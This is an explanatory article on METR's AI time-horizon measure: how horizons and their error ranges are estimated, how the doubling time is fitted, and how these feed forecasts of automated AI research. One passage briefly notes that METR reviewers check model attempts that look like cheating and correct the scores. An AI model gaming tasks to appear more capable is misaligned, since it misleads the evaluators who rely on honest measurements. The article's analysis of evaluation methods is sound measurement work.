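# From uncertain doubling times to uncertain dates for automated AI research

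## What is measured, what is forecast, and how one becomes the other

Many forecasts of when AI will automate AI research rely on one measurement, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability (50% unless stated otherwise), measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and publishes the figures that most forecasters use. The horizons of the best systems have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. A forecaster can therefore assume that a system with some much longer horizon could take over a given stage of AI research, and extrapolate the trend to estimate when systems will reach that horizon.

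The date matters because AI systems that do AI research would speed up the development of better ones. This has begun to some extent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration coming from AI. The forecasts concern a later stage, when AI systems no longer need people to do the research.

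### The time horizon

One of METR's tasks is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives the task's human time, the time it takes a skilled person, as 56 minutes. Human times were normally calculated from successful attempts by paid professionals, with a researcher's estimate used where there were no such attempts. Other tasks range from a three-second question about which of four file names is a shell script to an eight-hour job of making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

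To find a model's horizon, METR gives the model a set of software tools, runs it several times on every task, scores each run as a success or a failure, and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

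METR (2026) estimates h at about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in early 2025. The data-conversion script is therefore almost exactly at that model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If the factor is five, the curve implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% chance of completing a typical 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a typical five-hour one.

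METR corrects several misreadings of the term "time horizon" on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for an hour. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a one-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on each one-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

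METR's human times describe someone with the right skills but no knowledge of the project, such as a new hire. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make a small set of repairs to METR's own code. An hour of time horizon therefore corresponds to much less than an hour of work by an established researcher who knows the project.

### The task suites and the doubling time

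METR measures time horizons on a fixed suite of tasks, drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The March 2025 version, TH1.0, had 170 tasks. The January 2026 version, TH1.1, has 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so the times for the rest are estimates. The best models soon became too capable for TH1.1 as well, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on it are unreliable. The TH2 tasks followed in November 2026. Some are far longer than the old tasks and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

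The time horizon of frontier models, the best at the time of their release, rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in early 2025. That is a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings in about six years. If growth is exponential, the horizon doubles over a fixed period, called the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated this period by plotting the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line, whose slope gives the number of doublings per year. Their estimate was 207 days, or about seven months.

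Models released since 2023 have improved faster, with a doubling time that METR calculated as 131 days on TH1.1. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching 27 hours.

### What forecasters mean by automated AI research

Forecasters predict dates for different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two. One is the Automated Coder (AC), which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a company could still depend on people to choose experiments and interpret the results.

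The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) removes that dependence too. It is the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Both events are defined by what a company would prefer if it had to choose. Companies are unlikely to face that exact choice, so outsiders may find it hard to tell when either event has happened.

"99% automation of AI R&D" means that AI systems do 99% of the research and development work. This percentage does not measure how good the AI researchers are compared with the best people, or how much the remaining 1% matters. Research could still move only as fast as the few steps that people do. In February 2026, a METR researcher published a model for forecasting near-full automation of this kind. METR (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model.

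Dates for these events are not interchangeable. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave November 2027 as his median date for AC, meaning he thought it as likely as not to arrive by then. He also gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A reader who took both dates as forecasts of "automated AI research" would see a disagreement of about a year, though both were part of one person's consistent view. (By November he and his co-authors expected SAR in 2027.) Conversely, if one forecaster names 2029 for AC and another names 2029 for SAR, they appear to agree, but the second expects much faster progress.

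### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the best current model has a horizon H and the frontier horizon doubles every D months. Then the frontier horizon T months after that model's release is H × 2^(T/D). The forecaster picks a threshold horizon, the time horizon at which the forecast assumes that a stage of AI research is automated, and solves for T. This gives the basic formula:

date = release date of the current best model + doubling time × doublings remaining

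doublings remaining = log₂(threshold horizon / current horizon)

METR's November 2026 values are a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. To reach a threshold of one working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 2,000 / 27, or about 74. Six doublings give a factor of 64, so reaching 74 takes slightly more, about 6.2. At 3.6 months each, 6.2 doublings take about 22 months. If the 27-hour model came out in October 2026, for example, the frontier would reach 2,000 hours in August 2028.

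That date is only a forecast of when the time horizon will reach 2,000 hours, a round number chosen for the example. To treat it as a date for AC, SAR or 99% automation, the forecaster must also assume that the event requires a 2,000-hour horizon, which METR's measurements neither support nor refute. Lifland and colleagues, who have built forecasts on time horizons, consider it unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or even whether any finite horizon does.

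### Where error enters

The formula has four weak points: the current horizon, the doubling time, the assumption that growth stays exponential, and the threshold.

METR's error bars on a single model's horizon have usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A main contributor to the 2025 paper, writing for METR, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A factor-of-two error in the current horizon shifts the forecast date by only one doubling, which takes 3.6 months at the present pace.

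An error in the doubling time shifts the date more, because the formula multiplies it by the number of doublings remaining. In the example, one extra month per doubling delays the date by more than six months. But forecasters know the doubling time more precisely than any one horizon. A suite whose tasks happen to be easy for AI raises all models' horizons together and hardly changes the slope of the trend line. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertain human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

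Both are measurement error, meaning error in horizons and doubling times that comes from limited or noisy test data. METR could reduce it by building more long tasks and paying more people to attempt them.

Testing today's models cannot remove growth-curve uncertainty, the doubt about whether future growth will be exponential, faster or slower. A reasonable argument for faster growth is that an AI system able to do any intellectual work a person can, however long the job, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become superexponential first, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Nobody knows how soon or how sharply that would happen, and the same METR author pointed out that the single parameter for it in the AI Futures Model can move the arrival of AC anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

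The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time fitted to models that were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range could be too short for later models.

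The threshold is a matter of judgement. Doubling it adds one doubling to the number needed, just as halving the current horizon does, but the candidate thresholds differ much more than the estimates of the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to one working month of 167 hours, a twelfth of the year in the example. Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. No task in TH1.1 exceeds 30 hours, and all of METR's tasks at that stage were self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. The METR author asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with none. The question had no right answer because the suite contained no tasks with repeated human feedback.

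### What a range of dates means

METR's ranges are confidence intervals, which are built by a procedure that would cover the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, typically 95%. METR uses the bootstrap, which estimates error by re-running an analysis on many random resamples of the data. It redraws the groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the runs on each task, fits the curve again, and repeats this thousands of times. For Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5% of the repeats gave a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes and 2.5% gave one above 20 hours 25 minutes. These intervals reflect only the kinds of error that the resampling imitates, and METR (2026) acknowledges that they leave out noise in the human times.

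Most readers want to know the probability that the true value lies within a given range. A credible interval gives that probability, which a confidence interval does not. It comes from a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with assumptions about what was plausible beforehand, so the probability depends on those assumptions.

Forecasters usually state their probabilities as percentiles. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. She recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her 20th percentile was about 15 hours, her median 24 and her 80th percentile about 40. She therefore saw a 20% chance that the longest horizon would be below 15 hours and a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. Percentiles of dates work the same way. Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for AC had a 10th percentile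 of January 2027 and a 90th of April 2030, so he saw an 80% chance that AC would arrive between those dates. That range extends ten months before his median and 29 months after it. Date ranges are often lopsided because progress can stall for years, but a future event cannot happen before today.

An 80% range should be wide enough that, over many forecasts made the same way, about eight in ten such ranges contain the true date. One miss is only weak evidence of a bad method, since sound 80% ranges miss about one time in five. The forecaster also has to name the event and any conditions. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a deliberate slowdown would not count against their forecast.

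The range must also include all the uncertainty about the event being forecast. If a forecaster puts only the confidence interval for the doubling time through the formula, with growth fixed as exponential and the threshold fixed at 2,000 hours, the result leaves out uncertainty about the growth curve and the threshold. It may be a sound range for when the trend reaches 2,000 hours, assuming the trend continues, but it is incomplete as a range for when AI will automate AI research. The growth curve alone can move that date by two decades.

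## How to put an error range on one model's time horizon

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a success curve to the model's test results. To put an error range on that estimate, it refits the curve to many random resamples of the results and measures how much the horizon varies. The ranges are wide, with the widest for the newest models. They leave out several kinds of error, most of which METR has since tried to estimate.

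### Fitting the success curve

The TH1.1 suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families. A family is a group of 1 to 20 similar tasks, such as several levels of the same curve-fitting problem. A model typically attempts each task eight times, according to METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, though METR later gave the number as six on its web page. Reviewers check attempts that look like cheating and correct the scores where necessary. Each attempt then counts as a pass or a fail.

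The curve is the one from the previous section, in which t is the task's human time, h the 50% time horizon and β the slope. METR looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails as likely as possible. In practice it maximises this sum over all tasks:

sum of w × (S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p))

S is the share of the model's attempts at the task that succeeded, p is the probability of success the curve predicts for it, and w is the task's weight, which equals 1 / √(number of tasks in its family). Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR fits each model separately, so one model's results do not affect another's horizon.

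Once h and β are known, they give the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% success, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figures are about 12 hours for the 50% horizon and 70 minutes for the 80% horizon, so β is about 0.6. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. METR points out that a model that does better on very long tasks can therefore have a shorter 80% horizon, because those successes flatten the whole curve.

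### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

The error range comes from METR's three-level bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts. At each level, METR draws with replacement until it has as many items as it started with. Some families therefore appear two or three times in a draw, and on average more than a third are left out. METR recalculates the weights for each draw before refitting the curve.

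A simpler bootstrap would redraw only the attempts, about 1,800 per model. That would make the interval far too narrow, because repeated attempts at one task mostly have the same result. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen checked this on METR's data. Under a standard fit that treats attempts as independent, all of a model's attempts at a task should agree in about 60% of cases, but they agree in 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, and the width of the interval depends mainly on how many different tasks and families the suite has. According to the March note, the choice of tasks is the most important source of uncertainty.

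### The published intervals

The table below gives METR's estimates on TH1.1 for six models. The first five come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January announcement of the enlarged suite, and the last comes from Cotra. The second-to-last column is the estimate divided by the lower end of the interval, and the last column is the upper end divided by the estimate.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Factor below | Factor above |
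|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The better-known figure of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with its wider range, comes from the older TH1.0 suite.

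Because models partly share these errors, METR can compare two models somewhat more precisely than it can measure either one. Even so, one of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note that there is little point in asking whether a new model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### Why the range grows near the longest tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half, METR needs shorter tasks that the model usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails. The suite has plenty of both for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of an hour, but very few tasks that are long enough for Claude Opus 4.6 to usually fail. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours in the data. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

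Only a handful of tasks therefore limit the upper end of Opus 4.6's range. When a bootstrap draw misses most of the task families that Opus 4.6 fails, the refitted curve slopes down very gently and crosses 50% beyond the longest task in the suite. The upper end of the interval is 66 hours, but the longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so no observations support the curve at that length. With β at 0.6 and h at 12 hours, the curve still predicts a 37% success rate on 30-hour tasks, so METR observes only the upper part of the curve and has to infer the rest from the logistic formula.

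A gentle slope also magnifies small errors in the measured success rate. If Opus 4.6's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, with the same slope, its horizon would be nearly 24 hours. On a steeper curve, where the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the same ten-point increase would raise a one-hour horizon only to about 96 minutes.

The intervals are lopsided for two reasons. First, the errors are multiplicative, so a factor of two in each direction around four hours gives a range from two hours to eight, which reaches twice as far above the estimate as below it. This asymmetry would disappear if METR quoted horizons on a logarithmic scale. Second, many tasks of between one and eight hours show that Opus 4.6 can do at least that much, but few tasks show what it cannot do. Its range therefore extends by a factor of 5.5 upwards and only 2.3 downwards, which would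 be lopsided even on a logarithmic scale.

Adding more long tasks narrows the error range. When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1, which has about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR had kept the original suite small because it is expensive to create good tasks and to time people doing them. But newer models soon reached the limits of the new suite too. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

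*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how large the effect can be for a recent model. It tests GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from autumn 2026, without letting it write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and uses a different suite made up of existing benchmarks. Astra had reached the ceiling on ten of the shorter benchmarks, and there were few longer ones to balance them. The curve put its horizon at 150 minutes. The paper then adds ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumes that Astra fails all of them, which lowers the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. That assumption may be too harsh, but the original estimate lies well outside the new interval, so without long tasks the bootstrap would have been a poor guide to the error.

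Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours on the longer TH2 tasks for the best public models of late 2026. Applying METR's usual factor of two each way to the 27-hour estimate would give a range of 13.5 to 54 hours. If the estimate were as poorly constrained as the one for Opus 4.6, the range would be about 12 to 150 hours. Which range is more accurate depends on how many TH2 tasks are long enough for the best models to fail.

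### Errors that resampling repeats

The bootstrap repeats the same analysis on resampled data, so a mistake in the analysis recurs in every repeat and the interval doesn't reveal it. METR found such a mistake in early 2026. Its code used regularization, a penalty on steep slopes, and the penalty was strong enough to make every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction on 3 March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

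The choice of a logistic curve can matter more. This curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. In maximum likelihood fitting, the penalty for a failure is ten times as large where the curve predicted 99.9% success as where it predicted 50%, so failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower. METR tested the effect on Opus 4.6 by refitting the curve as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The new curve was steeper, which lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours.

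METR then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. Some cap the predicted success rate at 99.5%, some use curves with thicker tails, and some smooth the observed success rates. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the model's results on it. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best. With that curve, METR estimates a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, nearly a third shorter than the published one.

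Public tasks are another possible source of error, because a model may have seen them in training. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public. Leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, in either direction, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from the five TH1.1 tasks taken from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. On one of the five, Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects instead that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of work and that a few tasks strongly affect the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the 2025 suite covered the range from one to four hours, and that their topics were public.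 It argues that a company could therefore raise its score by training on similar material, even without meaning to.

The testing software also affects the estimate somewhat. In January 2026 METR switched from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the same TH1.0 tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, while the older GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Part of this was chance variation between attempts, though GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria. METR also tested three models with both systems on the new suite and found only minor differences.

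A harder problem to fix is that the bootstrap treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population. METR has no strict rule that defines this population. It mostly builds tasks that current models fail but that models might manage within a year or two. The move to TH1.1 is a rough test of how this affects the intervals. METR lists old and new estimates for seven models, and six of the new estimates fall within the old 95% intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose estimate fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old lower limit of 4.0. One miss in seven is more surprising than it would be with unrelated suites, because TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, some in revised form, which should have kept the estimates closer together. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

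The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 applies only to tasks like those in the suite, because time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

### Noise in the human times

METR's published intervals treat each task's human time as exact. To estimate the error in these times, METR compared people who had completed the same task, and found that 80% of single attempts fell within about a factor of three of the task's "true" length. Averaging several attempts reduces this error, and METR's noise model implies that 80% of averages of four successful attempts fall within a factor of about 1.65. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable measurements and relies on a single estimate, and 80% of these estimates fall within about a factor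 of four.

Most of the longest tasks have only estimated completion times, and some of these estimates are implausible. A contributor to HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks, reports in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 hours for the hard version.

Random errors of this kind bias horizon estimates. The longest recorded task times are especially likely to be too high, just as the top scorers in a single exam include many who were lucky. If a task listed at 20 hours really takes 10, a model that passes it appears to have passed a 20-hour task. This inflates the 50% horizons of models whose horizons are close to the longest tasks in the suite. The same errors lower 80% horizons, because some of the apparently short tasks that a model fails are really longer.

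METR's simplest check was to treat every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so far too high estimates for a few long tasks cannot fully explain the long horizons. But the check does not correct errors below eight hours, such as listing a two-hour task at six hours.

METR's second check, called SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), aims to remove the effect of the noise altogether. Nobody can take the noise out of the human times, but METR can add more and see what happens:

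1. METR estimates how much noise the human times already contain. Call this one dose.
2. It adds further noise, in various amounts, and creates 200 altered datasets for each amount.
3. It fits the success curve to each dataset and records the 50% horizon.
4. It fits a trend of the form horizon = observed horizon × e^(kλ), where λ is the number of added doses and k describes how quickly the horizon grows.
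5. It sets λ to −1, which takes away one dose and leaves an estimate of the horizon without noise.

The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published value. On this trend, adding one dose raises the horizon by about 56%, and removing one lowers it by 36%.

The last step is the weakest, because it extends the trend from simulations with λ above zero to a value below zero, where there are no data. The simulation results also vary widely. When METR added roughly as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. If removing the noise does the reverse, the true horizon could be anywhere from the published value to 60% below it, and METR says it cannot exclude any reduction in that range. SIMEX also requires METR to know the size and form of the noise. With one of the smoothing methods, the added noise sometimes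 produced curves that never crossed 50%, so there was no horizon to correct.

The correction brings the competing curves closer together. For Opus 4.6, four versions of the curve give uncorrected horizons from about 8 to 12 hours, but corrected horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. The single-slope curve's estimate falls by only 6% because noise affects it less. Two methods with different weaknesses therefore give similar answers, which is modest evidence that the 12-hour figure is too high.

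Outside reanalyses have the same problem. Jonas Moss thinks the intervals in his Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, are too narrow because he had to treat human times as known. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens METR's intervals by 14%.

### Whether longer always means harder

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by letting the data determine the shape. In the simpler of their two models, the log-odds of success, meaning log(p / (1 − p)), are

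α − β × f(log t)

where α is the ability of the AI system, β is a slope common to all systems, and f is a spline, a smooth curve assembled from short polynomial pieces. It may bend but may never fall as tasks get longer. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to a logistic curve with a common slope. METR had already tried fitting a separate spline to each system, without improving its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline to all 26 systems, which gives much more data for estimating its shape. Their second model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

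They divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both models predicted better than the single-slope logistic curve on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The gain comes from the nearly flat stretch of f between 2 and 30 minutes. If tasks of 4 and 15 minutes are about equally hard, a system's success rate barely changes between them, so a small improvement can greatly change the task length at which that rate crosses 50%. For systems with horizons in this stretch, some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The flatness may also be why the horizons of the two versions of GPT-4, which lie in this stretch, moved by 35% and 57% when METR changed its suite. For the strongest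 systems, the old and new curves almost coincide.

The nearly four doublings between 2 and 30 minutes therefore required little improvement. A system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of any length.

This affects METR's own chart less than it suggests. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, α, nearly matched METR's published horizons once rescaled, and matched them more closely than their own new horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption spreads the flat stretch over the whole range, so doublings on its chart correspond to fairly equal steps in ability even where the number of minutes is wrong. But forecasters who extend the chart to a threshold of months or years also need the minutes to be right. Nobody knows the shape of f beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay straight there.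 A new flat or steep stretch would change how much improvement each further doubling requires.

### Whether the published intervals are wide enough

The March note concludes that reasonable changes to the analysis "generally still leave us inside the CIs", and adds that these confidence intervals are very wide. For Opus 4.6, the estimate stays inside the interval when each of three changes is made separately. Using a common slope gives about 8 hours 20 minutes, using only private tasks gives 7 hours 11 minutes, and correcting for noise gives 7 hours 38 minutes. All three are above the interval's lower limit of 5.3 hours.

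This holds less well when changes are combined. With private tasks only and the noise correction, METR's standard curve gives 5 hours 20 minutes, two minutes above the limit. Two of the alternative curves give 5 hours 13 minutes and 5 hours 9 minutes, both below it. The strongest noise correction that METR cannot exclude, a reduction of 60%, would give 4.8 hours even with the public tasks included. For some of the GPT-4-era models, Nguyen and Fithian got estimates outside the published intervals just by using a better-fitting curve.

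Other corrections would raise the horizon. METR calculates human times only from successful attempts, although a person who gives up after five hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, which would put Opus 4.6 at 15 to 18 hours. Using the ordinary average of several people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the average human time by about 25%. Neither change would bring the estimate near the upper limit of 66 hours.

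Checking that the corrected estimate stays inside the published interval is a lenient test. The bootstrap measures how far the estimate would move with a different sample of tasks. Noise in the human times is a separate error, and correcting for it should move the whole interval, not just the estimate. If METR's central correction, a 36% reduction, applied equally to both ends, the range for Opus 4.6 would become roughly 3.4 to 42 hours. That shift is about two thirds of a doubling, while the published interval extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it. METR therefore has good reason to call the choice of tasks the larger problem, but a forecaster who starts from 12 hours is probably starting too high.

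## How to get a range for the doubling time from noisy horizons

METR calculates the doubling time from the slope of the trend line it fits to frontier models' horizons. It can estimate that slope more precisely than any single horizon, because horizons have grown several-thousandfold while the error in each is typically about a factor of two. The published intervals for the slope still leave out a good deal of uncertainty. For instance, changing the first year of data can move the estimate outside them.

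### Fitting the line

The line has the equation

log₂ h = a + b × release date

where h is a model's time horizon and b is the number of doublings per month. The doubling time is 1/b months. METR fits the line by ordinary least squares, which picks the a and b that minimise the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. With x for the release date and y for log₂ h, the slope is

b = sum of (x − mean x)(y − mean y) / sum of (x − mean x)²

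Five of METR's TH1.1 estimates are enough to show the calculation.

| Model | Months after GPT-4 | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.4 | 60 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 25.1 | 121 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | 28.8 | 214 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.4 | 320 | 8.3 |

The slope is 0.20 doublings a month, so the doubling time is 5.0 months, or 151 days. METR's own fit, which includes more of the models released since 2023, gives 131 days.

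METR gets the range by again bootstrapping over task families, tasks and attempts. Each resample of the test results gives a new set of horizons, and therefore a new line and a new doubling time. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times for the models from GPT-2 to o3. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

### Why the slope is better known than the horizons

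From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon grew by 11.7 doublings. Suppose METR's estimates for those two models were both wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions. The true growth would then be 9.7 or 13.7 doublings, and a doubling time calculated from the two models would be wrong by 15 to 20%. The same errors matter more over a shorter period, such as the one between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon grew by only 6.5 doublings between those models, so the true doubling time could be 44% longer or 24% shorter than the calculated one.

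With more than two models, how much an error in one model's horizon changes the doubling time depends on the model's position on the chart. In the five-model example, moving Claude Opus 4.5 from the bottom of its interval to the top (2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes) changes the doubling time only from 163 days to 138. Doing the same for GPT-4 changes it from 127 days to 181, because GPT-4 is almost two years older than the next model and no nearby point constrains the fitted line. METR's full trend depends in the same way on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose points are rough. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest available substitutes and plotted them at the original release dates. GPT-2 could not process enough text for METR's testing software, so METR gave it a score of zero on all the longer tasks.

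An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the slope. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, every base-2 logarithm is too high by one, and the whole line moves up by one. A suite of unusually easy tasks has roughly this effect, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the horizons.

Several of their results fit this explanation. Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than those at 50%, but they double at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. Models do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, but have improved on them at a similar rate. METR also found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, although the horizons were very different.

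The argument works best for models with similar horizons. METR estimated GPT-2's two-second horizon from tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds. o3's horizon of nearly two hours depends mostly on much longer tasks, written by different people and timed differently. If the long tasks happen to be easy for AI, o3's horizon rises and GPT-2's hardly changes, so the line becomes steeper.

### One draw of tasks for all models, or one for each

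Whether the bootstrap captures this depends on how METR draws the tasks. If it refits every model to the same draw, a draw with many easy tasks raises several horizons together. If it makes a fresh draw for each model, the horizons vary independently.

METR's descriptions leave unclear whether the bootstrap uses the same draw of tasks for all models. The shared-error argument in the 2025 paper treats a draw as common to all of them. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the bootstrap as done "independently for each LLM", though that passage explains the intervals for single horizons, not the interval for the trend.

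A common draw narrows the interval by removing the error that all models share, but widens it by preventing the errors of neighbouring models from cancelling out. Suppose eleven models have evenly spaced releases and equally uncertain horizons, and the correlation between two models' errors falls steadily with the time between their releases. A common draw then gives the narrower interval only if the errors of the first and last models have a correlation above about 0.6, and gives the wider one if the correlation is lower.

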